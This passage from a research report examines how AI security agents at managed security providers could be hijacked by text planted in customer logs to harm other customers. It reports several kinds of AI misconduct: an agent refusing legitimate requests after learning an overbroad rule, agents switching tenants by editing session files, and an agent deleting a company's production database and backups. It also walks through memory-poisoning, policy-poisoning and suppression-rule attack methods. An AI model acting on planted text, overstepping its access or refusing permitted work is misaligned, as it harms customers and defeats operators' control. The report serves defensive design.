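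In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) deliberately produced this kind of error. They tested SED, a defence that learns from attacks on an agent. After each task, one model call checks whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another call writes a rule, and the agent receives relevant rules in later tasks.

The protected agent managed a simulated workplace chat. The researchers hid an instruction in material it read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel, and it did. SED recognised the attack, but the rule it wrote was often against adding people to channels in general. Before the single planted instruction, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone. Afterwards it completed 18, and it refused at least one such request in each of ten runs. A second batch gave a milder result of 52%, so the size of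 the effect is uncertain.

The rule didn't affect unrelated tasks, and SED stopped all 60 later attempts at the original attack. An operator who measured only how well the defence blocked attacks would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary use afterwards brought the completion rate back to about 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

The attack worked only on models that obeyed the planted instruction. Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b usually did. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 refused every time, so SED had no harmful act to learn from. Such refusals might not protect a provider, because its rules come from attacks on customers' machines, and an intruder at customer A can carry out a real attack there without getting a model to do anything.

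Claiming that an attack had happened was much less effective. Noor and Jiang gave SED's judge ten forged audit logs, system notices and receipts describing harmful acts, and it rejected all of them because it assessed what the agent had done rather than what the text claimed. If a provider's agent judges evidence the same way, an intruder would have to stage an incident to get a rule written, which takes more effort and leaves more traces than planting a line in a log.

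SED also sometimes learned bad rules with no attacker involved, because its judge misclassified legitimate but sensitive actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

Better rule-writing reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the model that wrote the rule also saw a similar legitimate request, the completion rate rose from 52% to 82%. When SED tested each new rule on invented legitimate requests before saving it, the rate reached 88%. The agent still refused some requests even when the rule was correct, because it applied the rule too cautiously.

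Other rule-writing agents err in the opposite direction. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared human-written rules for spotting malicious messages with rules that an agent called ADÉ wrote from one example each. ADÉ's rules caught fewer malicious messages but raised far fewer false alarms. Such an agent would be less likely to disrupt other customers but would also protect them less.

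A suppression rule tells the system to ignore an event. Providers need many of these rules because so many alerts are false. An attacker at customer A could run a program named like a backup tool that copies worthless files at the same hour each night. The agent would close the alert each time and might eventually propose a rule to ignore the pattern. If the provider applied that rule to every customer, the attacker could later copy customer B's files in the same way without raising an alert.

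A suppressed alert would suit a thief better than a false block, because staff notice a broken service within minutes but are unlikely to notice an alert that never appears. The attacker might not need to break into customer A. They could sign up a small company as a customer of the provider and run the harmless version on that company's machines. Nobody has published a test of this attack, and it would fail at a provider that limits each suppression rule to the customer where the false alarms occurred.

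### Response playbooks

A playbook is a procedure for handling one type of incident, such as suspending an account after a suspicious sign-in. Analysts write most playbooks, and Huntress says its agent may not change its own playbooks. If an agent learned procedures from past work, an attacker could stage an incident at customer A, and the step that seemed to resolve it could become standard practice for other customers.

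A step can also be right for A and wrong for B without any deception in the record. Isolating the main file server might be sensible at a company with a spare, but would stop all work at a company without one. *OEP* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker gives an agent experiences that are correct where they occurred, along with warnings about the consequences of acting otherwise, and the agent turns them into general rules. The attack succeeded more than half the time against agents running GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

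Saved procedures may be especially easy to poison. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared three places where planted content can wait for a later task: the current session, the agent's memory and its reusable skills, which resemble playbooks. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), researchers added false rules to a collection of 60 genuine ones that a simulated military planning system consulted. With about five false rules in the collection, an average of 2.65 of them reached the model for each mission. The researchers inserted those rules directly, whereas an attacker at customer A would first have to get the provider's agent to write them.

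Shared playbooks can also leak information. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the hypothetical example of a laboratory's agent that records one scientist's methods in a shared playbook and later reveals that scientist's unpublished work while answering a colleague. A provider's agent might similarly reveal to customer B that customer A had suffered a break-in.

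### Agent memory and past cases

Some agents save notes after each task and search them when a similar task arrives. If a security agent did this, its verdict on an alert at customer A could influence its verdict on a similar alert at customer B. Because the agent writes most of the notes itself, an attacker has to influence only one case.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues showed how an ordinary user can harm other users without breaking any access rule. One of their targets was an agent that answers questions about hospital records and stores past answers as worked examples for all users. The attacker asked about one patient and added a remark that the patient's data had moved to another patient's number. The agent accepted the remark and stored its reasoning. The attacker then repeated the question with a shorter remark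 each time, until the stored example paired an ordinary question with the wrong reasoning. When someone else asked about the first patient, the agent could retrieve that example and look up the second patient instead.

Across three kinds of agent, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the attackers got their records into memory 98.2% of the time and misled the later user 76.8% of the time. The memory in these tests held almost no competing examples. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the hospital attack on GPT-4o mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory. With six genuine records in place, two of them about the same patient, the rate fell to 6.67%. Their test used one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the planted remark, so the figures are rough, but the drop is large.

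A provider with thousands of genuine past cases should therefore be harder to mislead about common alerts. It would have less protection when an alert is new and the only similar case is one the attacker staged.

The attacker in these two studies could talk to the agent directly, but an intruder at customer A can usually only leave text where a tool will find it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by adding one planted instruction to a single tool result. The agent then did a series of ordinary tasks, each in a fresh session, so the instruction could affect them only through the agent's memory. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in these later tasks with each of five memory systems.

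| Memory system | Similar tasks, basic text | Similar tasks, text refined for that system | Mixed tasks, after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The memory system mattered as much as the wording. Graphiti stored the planted text nearly every time but often returned related facts without it, so the agent seldom saw it again. Refining the text roughly tripled Letta's rate, but the rate dropped to zero when the memory already held a long history and the tasks were more varied.

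Low rates per task can still add up. With Memora, the attacker succeeded in only 5.3% of later tasks in the last column, but at least once in 45% of the sequences. A provider's agent may handle hundreds of alerts a day using the same memory. However, the model in the test was one of the weaker ones in Anthropic's injection comparison, and a stronger model might resist the planted text when it first appeared or when memory returned it.

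*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that one memory system returned planted notes for 90–95% of later questions on a related subject but only 3–8% of unrelated ones. This suggests that an attacker would stage a case resembling alerts that are common among other customers. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that text entering memory through tools or other agents corrupted them more often than text from users. Security agents receive telemetry through tools, so evidence planted in it would arrive by one of the riskier routes.

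Shared memory can mislead an agent even without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user gave an agent a reasonable local instruction, such as treating "last year" as the past 12 months, and another user then asked a related question. The first user's convention changed the second user's result in 57–71% of trials with GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that the convention could affect, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. In one of the two hospital databases they used, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers with no error message.

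The equivalent at a provider would be an analyst's accurate note that a strange nightly command at customer A is an approved backup. If the agent remembers the note but not that it applies only to customer A, it may dismiss the same command at customer B, where an intruder is running it. Removing such conventions before saving the memory worked well for chat messages, where the share of trials that went wrong fell from 57% to 6%. It worked less well when the memory also held program code, because the convention survived in the code. In the two hospital databases, 33% and 41% of trials still went wrong.

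Labelling each memory with its owner helps but isn't fully reliable. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that applied other users' preferences despite source labels and instructions not to. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examined memory that held several users' passwords and found that agents' behavior depended more on labels. Agents used someone else's password mainly when the memory lacked the current user's own and presented the other password as belonging to the current user.

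None of these experiments planted evidence at one company to change a decision at another. The hospital and workplace tests covered effects between users of the same organisation's agent, and MemoryDojo covered effects between types of task. *Securing the Agent* (2026) set up three artificial tenants, but it measured whether one tenant's searches returned another's documents. The results are still relevant to providers because a memory store that pools everyone's entries works the same way whether its users are colleagues or separate companies. A store that returns only the current customer's entries blocks this route, as does the fresh memory that CORTEX gives each alert. CrowdStrike, by contrast, advertises memory that its agents share across tenants.

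### What providers gain by sharing

Providers reply that shared learning stops attacks sooner, and the reasoning is sound because criminals reuse tools, addresses and account names. Huntress saw the name "oldadmin" at several ScreenConnect victims, and in October 2026 it could count affected tenants because it was watching many of them. A provider that kept each customer's evidence strictly apart would have to discover the same attack separately for each customer.

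There is little evidence on the size of this benefit, and none of it compares similar customers with and without shared learning. *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence: Does It Really Help?* (Jin et al., 2024) examined about six million shared threat records. Around 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared in the shared sources at least as early as on VirusTotal, but fingerprints of malicious files arrived much more slowly. Sharing can therefore be fast, but these figures don't measure how many attacks it prevented.

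In *Helping Hands* (2022), Bouwman and colleagues studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that shared threat information during the Covid-19 pandemic. When the group added domains to its block list, existing systems already detected 58% of them, but only 25% of those related to Covid-19, so the group did contribute something new. The group checked members' suggestions against VirusTotal before listing them. This kept false entries rare but also excluded many of the suggested domains, because a check that relies on other companies' verdicts tends to reject domains those companies haven't seen yet.

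## How much damage could one hijacked agent do, and how likely is it?

A hijacked agent can harm other customers only through the tools its provider has given it. An agent that can disable accounts can lock a company's staff out for a morning, and one that can run scripts can put ransomware on the company's machines. The damage also depends on how many customers the agent's credential covers and how quickly someone stops it.

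### Which actions do the most harm

The table ranks response actions from least to most harmful, assuming the agent takes each one once, against one target at customer B.

| Action | Effect on customer B | How to undo it | Could it spread malware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a domain or file | A website or program stops working | Remove the entry and restore any quarantined files | No |
| Disable an account | One person or automated service loses access | Re-enable the account | No |
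| Isolate a machine | The machine goes offline, along with anything that depends on it | Release it from the console, or by hand if that fails | No |
| Switch off protection | Nothing visible | Restore the setting, once someone notices | Only with another way in |
| Delete data | Records disappear | Restore a backup, if one survives | No |
| Run a script | Whatever the script does | Often by rebuilding the machine | Yes |

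Most of these actions cause outages, and an attacker who isolates a machine loses their own connection to it. Switching off protection is more useful to an intruder, and one call can do it. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists a command that removes a machine from Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR. But the attacker would still need a separate way into B to exploit this.

Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes a button that releases an isolated machine at any time, but Microsoft warns that machines behind a web proxy may not recover. A machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN can't reach Microsoft's service once isolated, so it presumably never receives the release order. If a laptop is off when the isolation order goes out, Microsoft keeps retrying for up to three days, so an order sent at night could still be cutting off laptops the next morning.

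The damage depends more on which machines are isolated than on how many. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual computers on one physical machine, cuts off all of those virtual computers. A small company may keep its files, accounts and sign-in service on one such server, so a single tool call would stop all three. When an analyst tries to cut off a router, Microsoft shows a warning but lets the analyst continue. The warning protects B only if whoever is acting wants to avoid harm.

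When the release button fails, someone has to repair each machine individually. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, from the managed detection provider Red Canary, recommends restarting the machine first. If that fails, an administrator downloads a release script, copies it to the machine and runs it there. Each script works on only one Windows machine and expires after three days. If an attacker isolated all 30,000 machines at the illustrative provider and one in ten stuck, staff would have to repair 3,000 machines. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, but even a low rate would mean a lot of manual work.

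Some actions affect a whole customer at once. Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* includes banning a file across an entire organisation.

Running scripts is the most dangerous action because the attacker decides what the script does. Microsoft's *Investigate entities on devices using live response* describes a remote shell that lets an analyst copy a file to a machine and run scripts there. An agent with this tool could install ransomware at customer B, much as the Kaseya attackers did through VSA. It could also delete files, though on Windows the tool can restore a file that it removed.

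Microsoft's default settings make this harder. Scripts must come from a library, and only users with permission to manage security settings can add to it. PowerShell scripts also need a digital signature unless an administrator has waived the rule. An agent without that permission could run only scripts already in the library. However, cancelling a command in Microsoft's portal doesn't stop it on the machine, so an analyst who spotted the attack midway might be unable to interrupt it.

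Some designers sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may end a session or isolate an email by itself but needs human permission to wipe data or destroy a credential. This rule would prevent the worst outcomes in the table but still allow an attacker to isolate many customers' main servers, because isolation counts as reversible.

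### How many customers each design exposes

The next table applies four designs to the hypothetical provider, which has 200 customers with 150 machines each. The figures are illustrative upper limits, assuming the intruder at customer A fully controls the agent.

| Design | Customers within reach | Machines within reach | Customers exposed besides A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parent credential | 200 | 30,000 | 199 |
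| One credential per team of 25 customers | 25 | 3,750 | 24 |
| One credential per case | 1 | 150 | 0 |
| One credential per case, with a shared block list | 1, or 200 for blocking | 150, or 30,000 for blocking | 199, for blocking only |

The team design limits the attack to about as many customers as one MSP hit in the Kaseya attack had. With a shared block list, an attacker can interrupt work at up to 200 customers but can't install anything there. The actual number would be lower, because blocking a domain harms only the customers that use it.

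Narrow credentials also make an attack on any given customer less likely, because fewer other customers can serve as the way in. Suppose each customer has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of hosting an intruder who hijacks the agent and attacks every customer it can reach. With a parent credential, the chance that customer B is attacked through another customer is 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 18% a year. With team credentials it is 1 − 0.999²⁴, or about 2.4%, and with a credential per case it is zero. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented and may be far too high, but if the true chance is small, B's risk is still about eight times higher with a parent credential than with a team credential.

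A provider can be exposed even if its credentials are narrow on average. Baig and colleagues report that most logins in their hotel system cover few hotels, while those of portfolio operators cover many more. A security provider could similarly give its eight daytime teams narrow credentials but let one night-shift agent cover all 200 customers. An attacker could then target that agent by triggering an alert at night.

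### How speed and detection limit the harm

If an agent can reach *R* machines and isolates *r* of them a minute, and someone stops it after *t* minutes, the number of machines it isolates is at most

min(*R*, *r* × *t*).

At five machines a minute, a hijacked agent would isolate 50 in ten minutes. If the provider's software offers a bulk call, a single one could isolate all 30,000 before anyone noticed.

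Microsoft's published limits for *Isolate machine* are 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour, with one machine per call. It is less clear whether a provider's application gets one quota for all its customers or one for each. Rubeste, in *Windows Defender APT API ratelimited far below maximum*, posted an error message suggesting that Microsoft counts calls separately for each tenant. This is weak evidence because it comes from one user and concerns a different command. The table below shows how many machines an agent with a parent credential could isolate in each case.

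| Limit on isolations | Stopped after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 a minute | 50 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Microsoft's limits, one quota for all customers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| Microsoft's limits, one quota per customer | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| One bulk call | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

In the third row, the agent could isolate each customer's 150 machines within two minutes, but only by sending thousands of calls at once. An agent that writes out each call itself would be much slower, although it might start a program to make the calls. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, with no attacker involved. At that rate, over 250 calls a minute, an agent could isolate 30,000 machines in about two hours if nothing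 else limited it.

Ten minutes is an optimistic detection time. ConnectWise took nearly two days to switch off access to its backup application in October 2026. At five isolations a minute, an agent could cut off about 14,000 machines in that time, almost half the provider's total.

Rate limits also restrict how many actions an agent can take, but not how much harm each action does. An attacker limited to 50 isolations would choose the main server at each of 50 customers. With a team credential, the same 50 isolations could reach at most 25 customers. A rate limit does even less against an agent that can run scripts, because malware on one machine can often spread through the rest of a company by itself. Microsoft lets one user open five live response sessions at a time. If each session took two minutes, a hijacked agent could put a malicious file on one machine at each of the 200 customers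 in 80 minutes.

### Compared with the Kaseya attack

The Kaseya attackers needed a flaw that Kaseya hadn't yet fixed and a working exploit for it. Planting text in a log requires neither, but an attacker would still have to guess what tools the provider's agent has, how those tools identify customers and what wording the model will follow.

Phishing may be easier than either. According to Sophos, the phishing site in the January 2025 Qilin attack showed its fake ScreenConnect login page only to people who followed the emailed link and sent everyone else, including researchers, to the real service.

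VSA also gave the attackers more power than most agents would, since it ran any command they sent. Someone who hijacked an agent that can only act on accounts, such as Blackpoint Cyber's or Pondurance's, could stop a company from working but couldn't encrypt its files. Only an agent that can run scripts would give an attacker nearly as much power as VSA did.

A hijacked agent would not clearly be faster than VSA, which could command whole groups of machines at once. An agent that makes one call at a time would reach customers one after another, so if the first few complained quickly, the rest could be protected. An agent with a bulk tool would be at least as fast as VSA.

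VSA was far more reliable for attackers than a hijacked agent would be. Managed machines ran whatever the server sent, and the attackers could rehearse on their own copy of the software. A model may refuse an instruction, carry out only part of it or write the wrong identifier. It may also expose the attack, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in Shah's test.

A hijacked agent would be harder for a customer to spot in its own records than an intruder misusing a remote management tool. Such an intruder can leave odd traces on the victim's machines. Huntress' *RMMs* gives the example of Windows sign-in records that listed the machine's own address as the source, a sign that a remote tool had carried the connection. With a hijacked agent, customer B's records would show only a routine action by the provider's agent. Microsoft's isolation command requires a comment giving a reason, but the hijacked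 agent would write that too. The planted text would be in customer A's logs, which B can't see. Only the provider could connect that text to the action on B's machines, and only if it kept a record of what the agent had read.

### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, no widely reported incident involves an attacker hijacking a security provider's agent, or such an agent harming several customers by mistake. The closest cases each include some of the steps in such an incident.

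Criminals have started using planted text to attack AI security tools. Help Net Security summarises a report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on attacks it investigated in March 2026. A group known as TeamPCP stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the scanners followed the injected instructions. A tool that scans code also usually can't act on other companies' machines.

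In one Mandiant test, the testers told a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a key to an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code. The assistant copied confidential code there, because GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. An intruder at customer A couldn't talk to the assistant directly, as the testers did, but the same story might still work if planted in a log, where genuine notes about approved tests are common.

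Researchers have also attacked an AI component through monitoring records, in a flaw called GrafanaGhost. MSSP Alert's *Six AI Vulnerabilities, Three Attack Patterns, One Dangerous Service Gap*, a column by an executive of the security company Kiteworks, describes how it worked in Grafana, a product for displaying monitoring data:

1. The researchers put instructions in a web address, which Grafana recorded as routine traffic.
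2. An AI process with system-level access later read the record.
3. The process built a dashboard that nobody had asked for and hid sensitive data in its image links, which made the data accessible from outside.

The Grafana case resembles the first half of an attack on a provider, because an outsider's text went into a log and then to a model with wide permissions. It leaked information from the organisation running Grafana but didn't reach a second customer.

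Agents have also caused serious damage without an attacker. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* reports that an AI agent trying to finish a task took nine seconds to delete the entire production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental firms. PocketOS serves many rental firms, so the deletion presumably affected a lot of them. This makes it the closest case to an agent harming several customers at once, although PocketOS is not a security provider.

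The October attack through ConnectWise is the best evidence of how fast an attack can move between customers. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins to customers' tenants in under four minutes, using four stolen application credentials. At that pace, an attacker could enter every tenant at the illustrative provider in under four minutes. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026), a separate password-guessing campaign peaked at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, but every attempt failed. Singh (2026), in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*, cites this higher rate for attempts against customers' tenants and also reports Microsoft's caution that a successful sign-in doesn't prove the attackers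 took any data.

The best-known rogue agents of 2026 broke out of tests at AI companies, such as when OpenAI's models compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, reports that security executives think these cases may not apply broadly to ordinary businesses, partly because some of the tests deliberately reduced the safeguards. One executive, Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv, still called the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern", though none of the incidents she was discussing involved a managed security provider's agent.

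The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A provider that found its agent isolating the wrong customer's server might treat it as a false alarm, and the customer could not tell whether the agent had been hijacked. Blackpoint Cyber and Pondurance announced their autonomous agents only in 2026, so attackers have also had little time to study them.

### How likely is it?

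The main concern is that one provider has access to many customers. ConnectWise described MSPs as "a path into every client they serve", according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the same is true of a security provider with a parent credential. Its agent also works so fast that people have little time to step in.

An attacker could sign up a small company as a customer and plant whatever they liked in its logs, without having to break into customer A. They would also get feedback that an ordinary intruder lacks, because customers receive reports on their alerts and can see which ones the agent closes. The provider would have the attacker's contract and payment details, but a provider that sells through general IT companies may never deal with the end customer directly. No public report describes anyone doing this, and the cost or a provider's checks on new customers could discourage it.

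To harm customer B, the agent has to read and follow the planted text, and it needs a harmful tool that works without approval, a credential that covers B and some way to identify B. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives a small number that can mislead, because whether the credential covers B doesn't change from one attempt to the next. Suppose that one provider in ten has the risky set-up and that a patient attacker succeeds against one in five of those. The chance of success is 2% against a provider picked at random, but 20% against one with the risky set-up. An attacker also has many chances to make the model follow planted text, whereas at a well-designed provider the other steps fail every time.

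Newer models make the attack harder, and a provider that uses one as resistant as Claude Opus 5 is much less likely to have an agent hijacked. Some providers also keep people in charge of decisions. Expel (2026), a managed detection provider, says its staff make the judgement calls during an incident, though this is the company's description of its own service. A person who relies on an agent's summary can still approve a bad action, but the attacker would have to fool both the agent and the person.

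The strongest argument against expecting this attack soon is that attackers have better options. A stolen password or a flaw in a remote management tool, such as the 2024 login flaw in ScreenConnect, gives them reliable control of the tool. According to Huntress' *A Catastrophe For Control*, ScreenConnect's maker, ConnectWise, had already fixed the copies it hosted, but customers who ran their own had to install the update themselves.

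Attackers also have their own AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) reports Microsoft's account of an attack on an internet provider, in which the intruders queried subscriber records seven minutes after their first detected activity. Microsoft concluded that an AI attack tool had assisted with parts of the operation. The intruders retried rapidly, which left many traces for defenders to find, but they did not need to hijack anyone else's agent.

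A ransomware group would also gain little from an agent that can only isolate machines and disable accounts. Such groups make money by encrypting files or threatening to publish stolen ones, and a provider can reverse most isolations without paying a ransom. The agent would be more useful to an attacker who wants an outage for its own sake, such as a hostile state, or who needs to lock a company's administrators out during another attack.

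These comparisons depend on the provider. One that runs an unpatched remote management tool, or whose staff fall for phishing emails, has more urgent weaknesses than its agent. A provider that has dealt with those problems still has to read logs that attackers can write to, because monitoring them is the service it sells. If its agent also holds a parent credential, text planted in those logs may be the easiest way left to reach its customers.

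## Which designs keep the damage inside one customer, and what do they cost?

The safest designs don't let the model choose which customer it acts on. If the agent working on customer A's case holds a credential that works only at A, a successful injection can still harm A but has no direct way to reach customer B. Other designs, such as human approval or a cap on how many customers an agent may act on, limit the damage when that separation is missing or fails. Nobody has published a test of these designs at a security provider, so the measurements below come from other kinds of software and from simulations.

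### Five rules from the hotel system

Baig and colleagues, who ran the hotel-booking test, set five rules that should hold even if an attacker controls the agent:

1. No tool takes a tenant as an argument. The booking tool accepts things like a status, a date and a maximum number of results, so the agent has no way to write a request for another hotel.
2. The server takes the list of permitted hotels only from a signed credential. The login service signs the list, and the server checks the signature. A proxy in front of the server removes any other claim of identity that a caller adds.
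3. The filter by hotel sits below the tools. Otherwise, a programmer who forgets the filter in a new tool creates a leak that produces no error message.
4. The filter covers every table that a query joins. A search for one hotel's bookings must not bring back guest records that belong to another.
5. All results pass through one function that masks phone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth. It has no off switch.

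Small errors can undo these rules. The researchers found that Python's usual test for a digit also accepts digits from other scripts. A permission written with Arabic-Indic numerals would therefore have granted access to the hotel with the same number, although an administrator reading the list would have seen two different names.

The third rule has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the database itself rejects any query that bypasses the filter. In the weak form, every query is supposed to pass through one module of the application, but code that bypasses the module can read every hotel's records. Fandaqah's live system uses the weak form because the strong one requires changes to its production database. The researchers tested the strong form only on a local copy.

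A security provider can apply the rules on arguments, credentials and output to any tool it writes. Whoever runs the database has to enforce the rules on filtering and joins. For most EDR products that is the vendor, but a provider that keeps customers' logs in its own store would have to enforce those rules itself.

### Why a provider needs more than the five rules

The rules confine an agent to what its login is entitled to access, E(*p*), which at a provider may cover all 200 customers. They even let the agent choose among those customers. For example, where a login covers several hotels, a tool may list them, and the server checks only that the agent's choice is on the list.

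The logs might not show the problem afterwards either. Fandaqah's log records which tables a query touched but not which hotel's data it requested, so a query for the wrong hotel on the login's list looks the same as a correct one.

A provider therefore has to shrink E(*p*) to one customer for the length of one case.

### A credential for each case

CrowdStrike's platform already offers the main ingredient. CrowdStrike's *OAuth2* describes how a provider requests an access token, a temporary key, and can lock it to a single child account. A provider could build the rest as follows:

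1. An alert arrives from customer A. Ordinary software records A as the customer for the case, using the identifier that the EDR attaches and nothing from the log text.
2. A broker, a small program with no language model in it, holds the parent credential. It requests a token locked to A's child account.
3. The broker passes the token to the tool server, which attaches it to each call. The agent supplies only the action and the machine.
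4. The broker revokes the token when the case closes. If it fails to, the token expires after 30 minutes.

If planted text then makes the agent ask for one of B's machines, the platform should refuse, because the token has no rights there. This restriction is optional, though, and a token request that leaves out the child account presumably produces a token for the parent, so the broker should reject such requests.

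The agent must not be able to change any part of this arrangement. In the hotel test, twelve agents switched to another hotel by editing or replacing the file that named their session's hotel. A signed token stops an agent from changing the list of customers inside it, but not from getting a different token. An agent could get a valid token for B if it could edit the customer field of its case or read the parent secret from a settings file. The broker should therefore run on a separate computer and take the customer from a record the agent can't change.

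In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for Sophos, McKerchar warns about a weaker version of this design, in which the agent composes the whole network request and a proxy adds the secret. A hijacked agent could then send the request, secret included, to the attacker's server. In the stronger version, the agent can only choose from fixed tools, and a separate process makes the call. McKerchar found no single project that provides all of it ready-made. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* describes a similar arrangement for Amazon's cloud, in which the tool server uses information about the current tenant to obtain a credential for that tenant. This protects customers only if the model can't write that information.

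### What narrow credentials stopped in tests

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured how much difference narrow credentials make. Hagverdiyev gave five small open-weight models simple tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, with planted text that asked for something else, such as deleting a file. Each model's chosen request was then sent unchanged to the service under a broad credential and under three kinds of narrow credential.

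With the broad credential, the service carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of the models' decisions, depending on the model, but with the narrow credentials it carried out none. The models were equally misled in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the service's refusals. The narrow credentials blocked none of the 2,463 requests that the tasks permitted. After a refusal, the models continued safely 54% to 100% of the time, although the test did not check whether they finished the task correctly.

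The zero is partly due to people having written down exactly which actions and files each task needed. A provider couldn't do that by hand for every alert, but it could easily write the rule that matters most for other customers, that a case at customer A never touches any other customer.

Narrow credentials also help when one agent hands work to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions. An agent that inherited its caller's credential could take all 8,100. When a broker issued a new, narrower token at each hand-over, a hijacked agent could take 1.5 on average. That number depends on the agent's task, not the size of the environment, so adding customers would not increase the exposure. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. The scenarios were synthetic, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product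 of this kind.

None of three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) limits an agent's authority by default, according to the same paper. MCP's authorisation rules tie each token to one server but don't narrow the token's permissions when one agent delegates to another. A provider that builds on these tools has to add the limits itself.

A credential for each case blocks the most direct route, in which the agent names another customer in a tool call. It doesn't protect customer A, and it doesn't help if the platform has a flaw like the one Mollema found in Entra ID. Damage can still spread through shared block lists and memories if the agent can write to them. The broker also becomes a valuable target, because a thief who stole its parent credential could reach all 200 customers, much as the October attackers did with ConnectWise's. But the broker never reads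 logs, so planted text can't influence it.

### What the separation costs in speed

Filtering below the tools made some of Fandaqah's queries much slower. A login there can cover several hotels, so the database has to check each record's hotel against a list. An index, a sorted lookup table, normally lets a database jump to one hotel's records. But the obvious ways to check a list wrap the hotel column in a function, which forces the database to read the whole index. The table shows the results for a login that covers three hotels.

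| How the query checks the hotel | Median time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Function that searches a list in JSON, a common text format | 5,781 |
| Function that searches a list separated by commas | 1,330 |
| Join against a small temporary table of permitted hotels | 101 |
| List of hotels written directly into the query | 81 |
| Query that the live system sends | 453 |

The slowest form took 57 times as long as the join, and both returned the same records. The join leaves the hotel column bare, so the database can use the index on it again, but about a fifth of the tables had no such index. Writing the list into each query was slightly faster than the join, but the application would then have to assemble the filter every time, which the third rule is meant to avoid.

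But 91% of the live system's extra time compared with a bare query came from excluding deleted records, because no index covered that check together with the hotel. Baig and colleagues expect a new index to fix this, but they couldn't test that because they had only a read-only copy of the database. With the live system's query, response times also jumped from about one second to ten when the login covered 15 hotels instead of 10.

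A credential for a single customer avoids the list, so it should remove the 57-fold problem, but queries could still be slow. For one hotel, the live system took 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the strong form of the filter. The live system also opens a new connection for every request so that no user inherits another's access, which added 0.6 seconds on a slow network path. Even two seconds per call would hardly matter to a security agent. CORTEX made 3.1 tool calls per alert, so the delay would add about six seconds to a median of 152.

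### Separate agents, and separating reading from acting

A provider can also run a separate agent for each customer, with its own memory, files and tool connection. This prevents the mix-up in the hotel test, where some agents used a neighbouring session's file. It also stops an agent working on one customer's case from retrieving text planted in another customer's memory. Separate agents give little protection if they all hold the same parent credential.

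The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with the cyber agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, illustrates the danger with a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the old permissions to reach account tools, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

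A provider with 200 customers would have 200 agents to configure and update, and CrowdStrike's older tool server would need 200 running copies. Starting a fresh agent with an empty memory for each case, as CORTEX does, gives much of the same protection with less upkeep. With either design, an agent can't draw on similar cases elsewhere, and text that hijacks one copy will probably work on the others.

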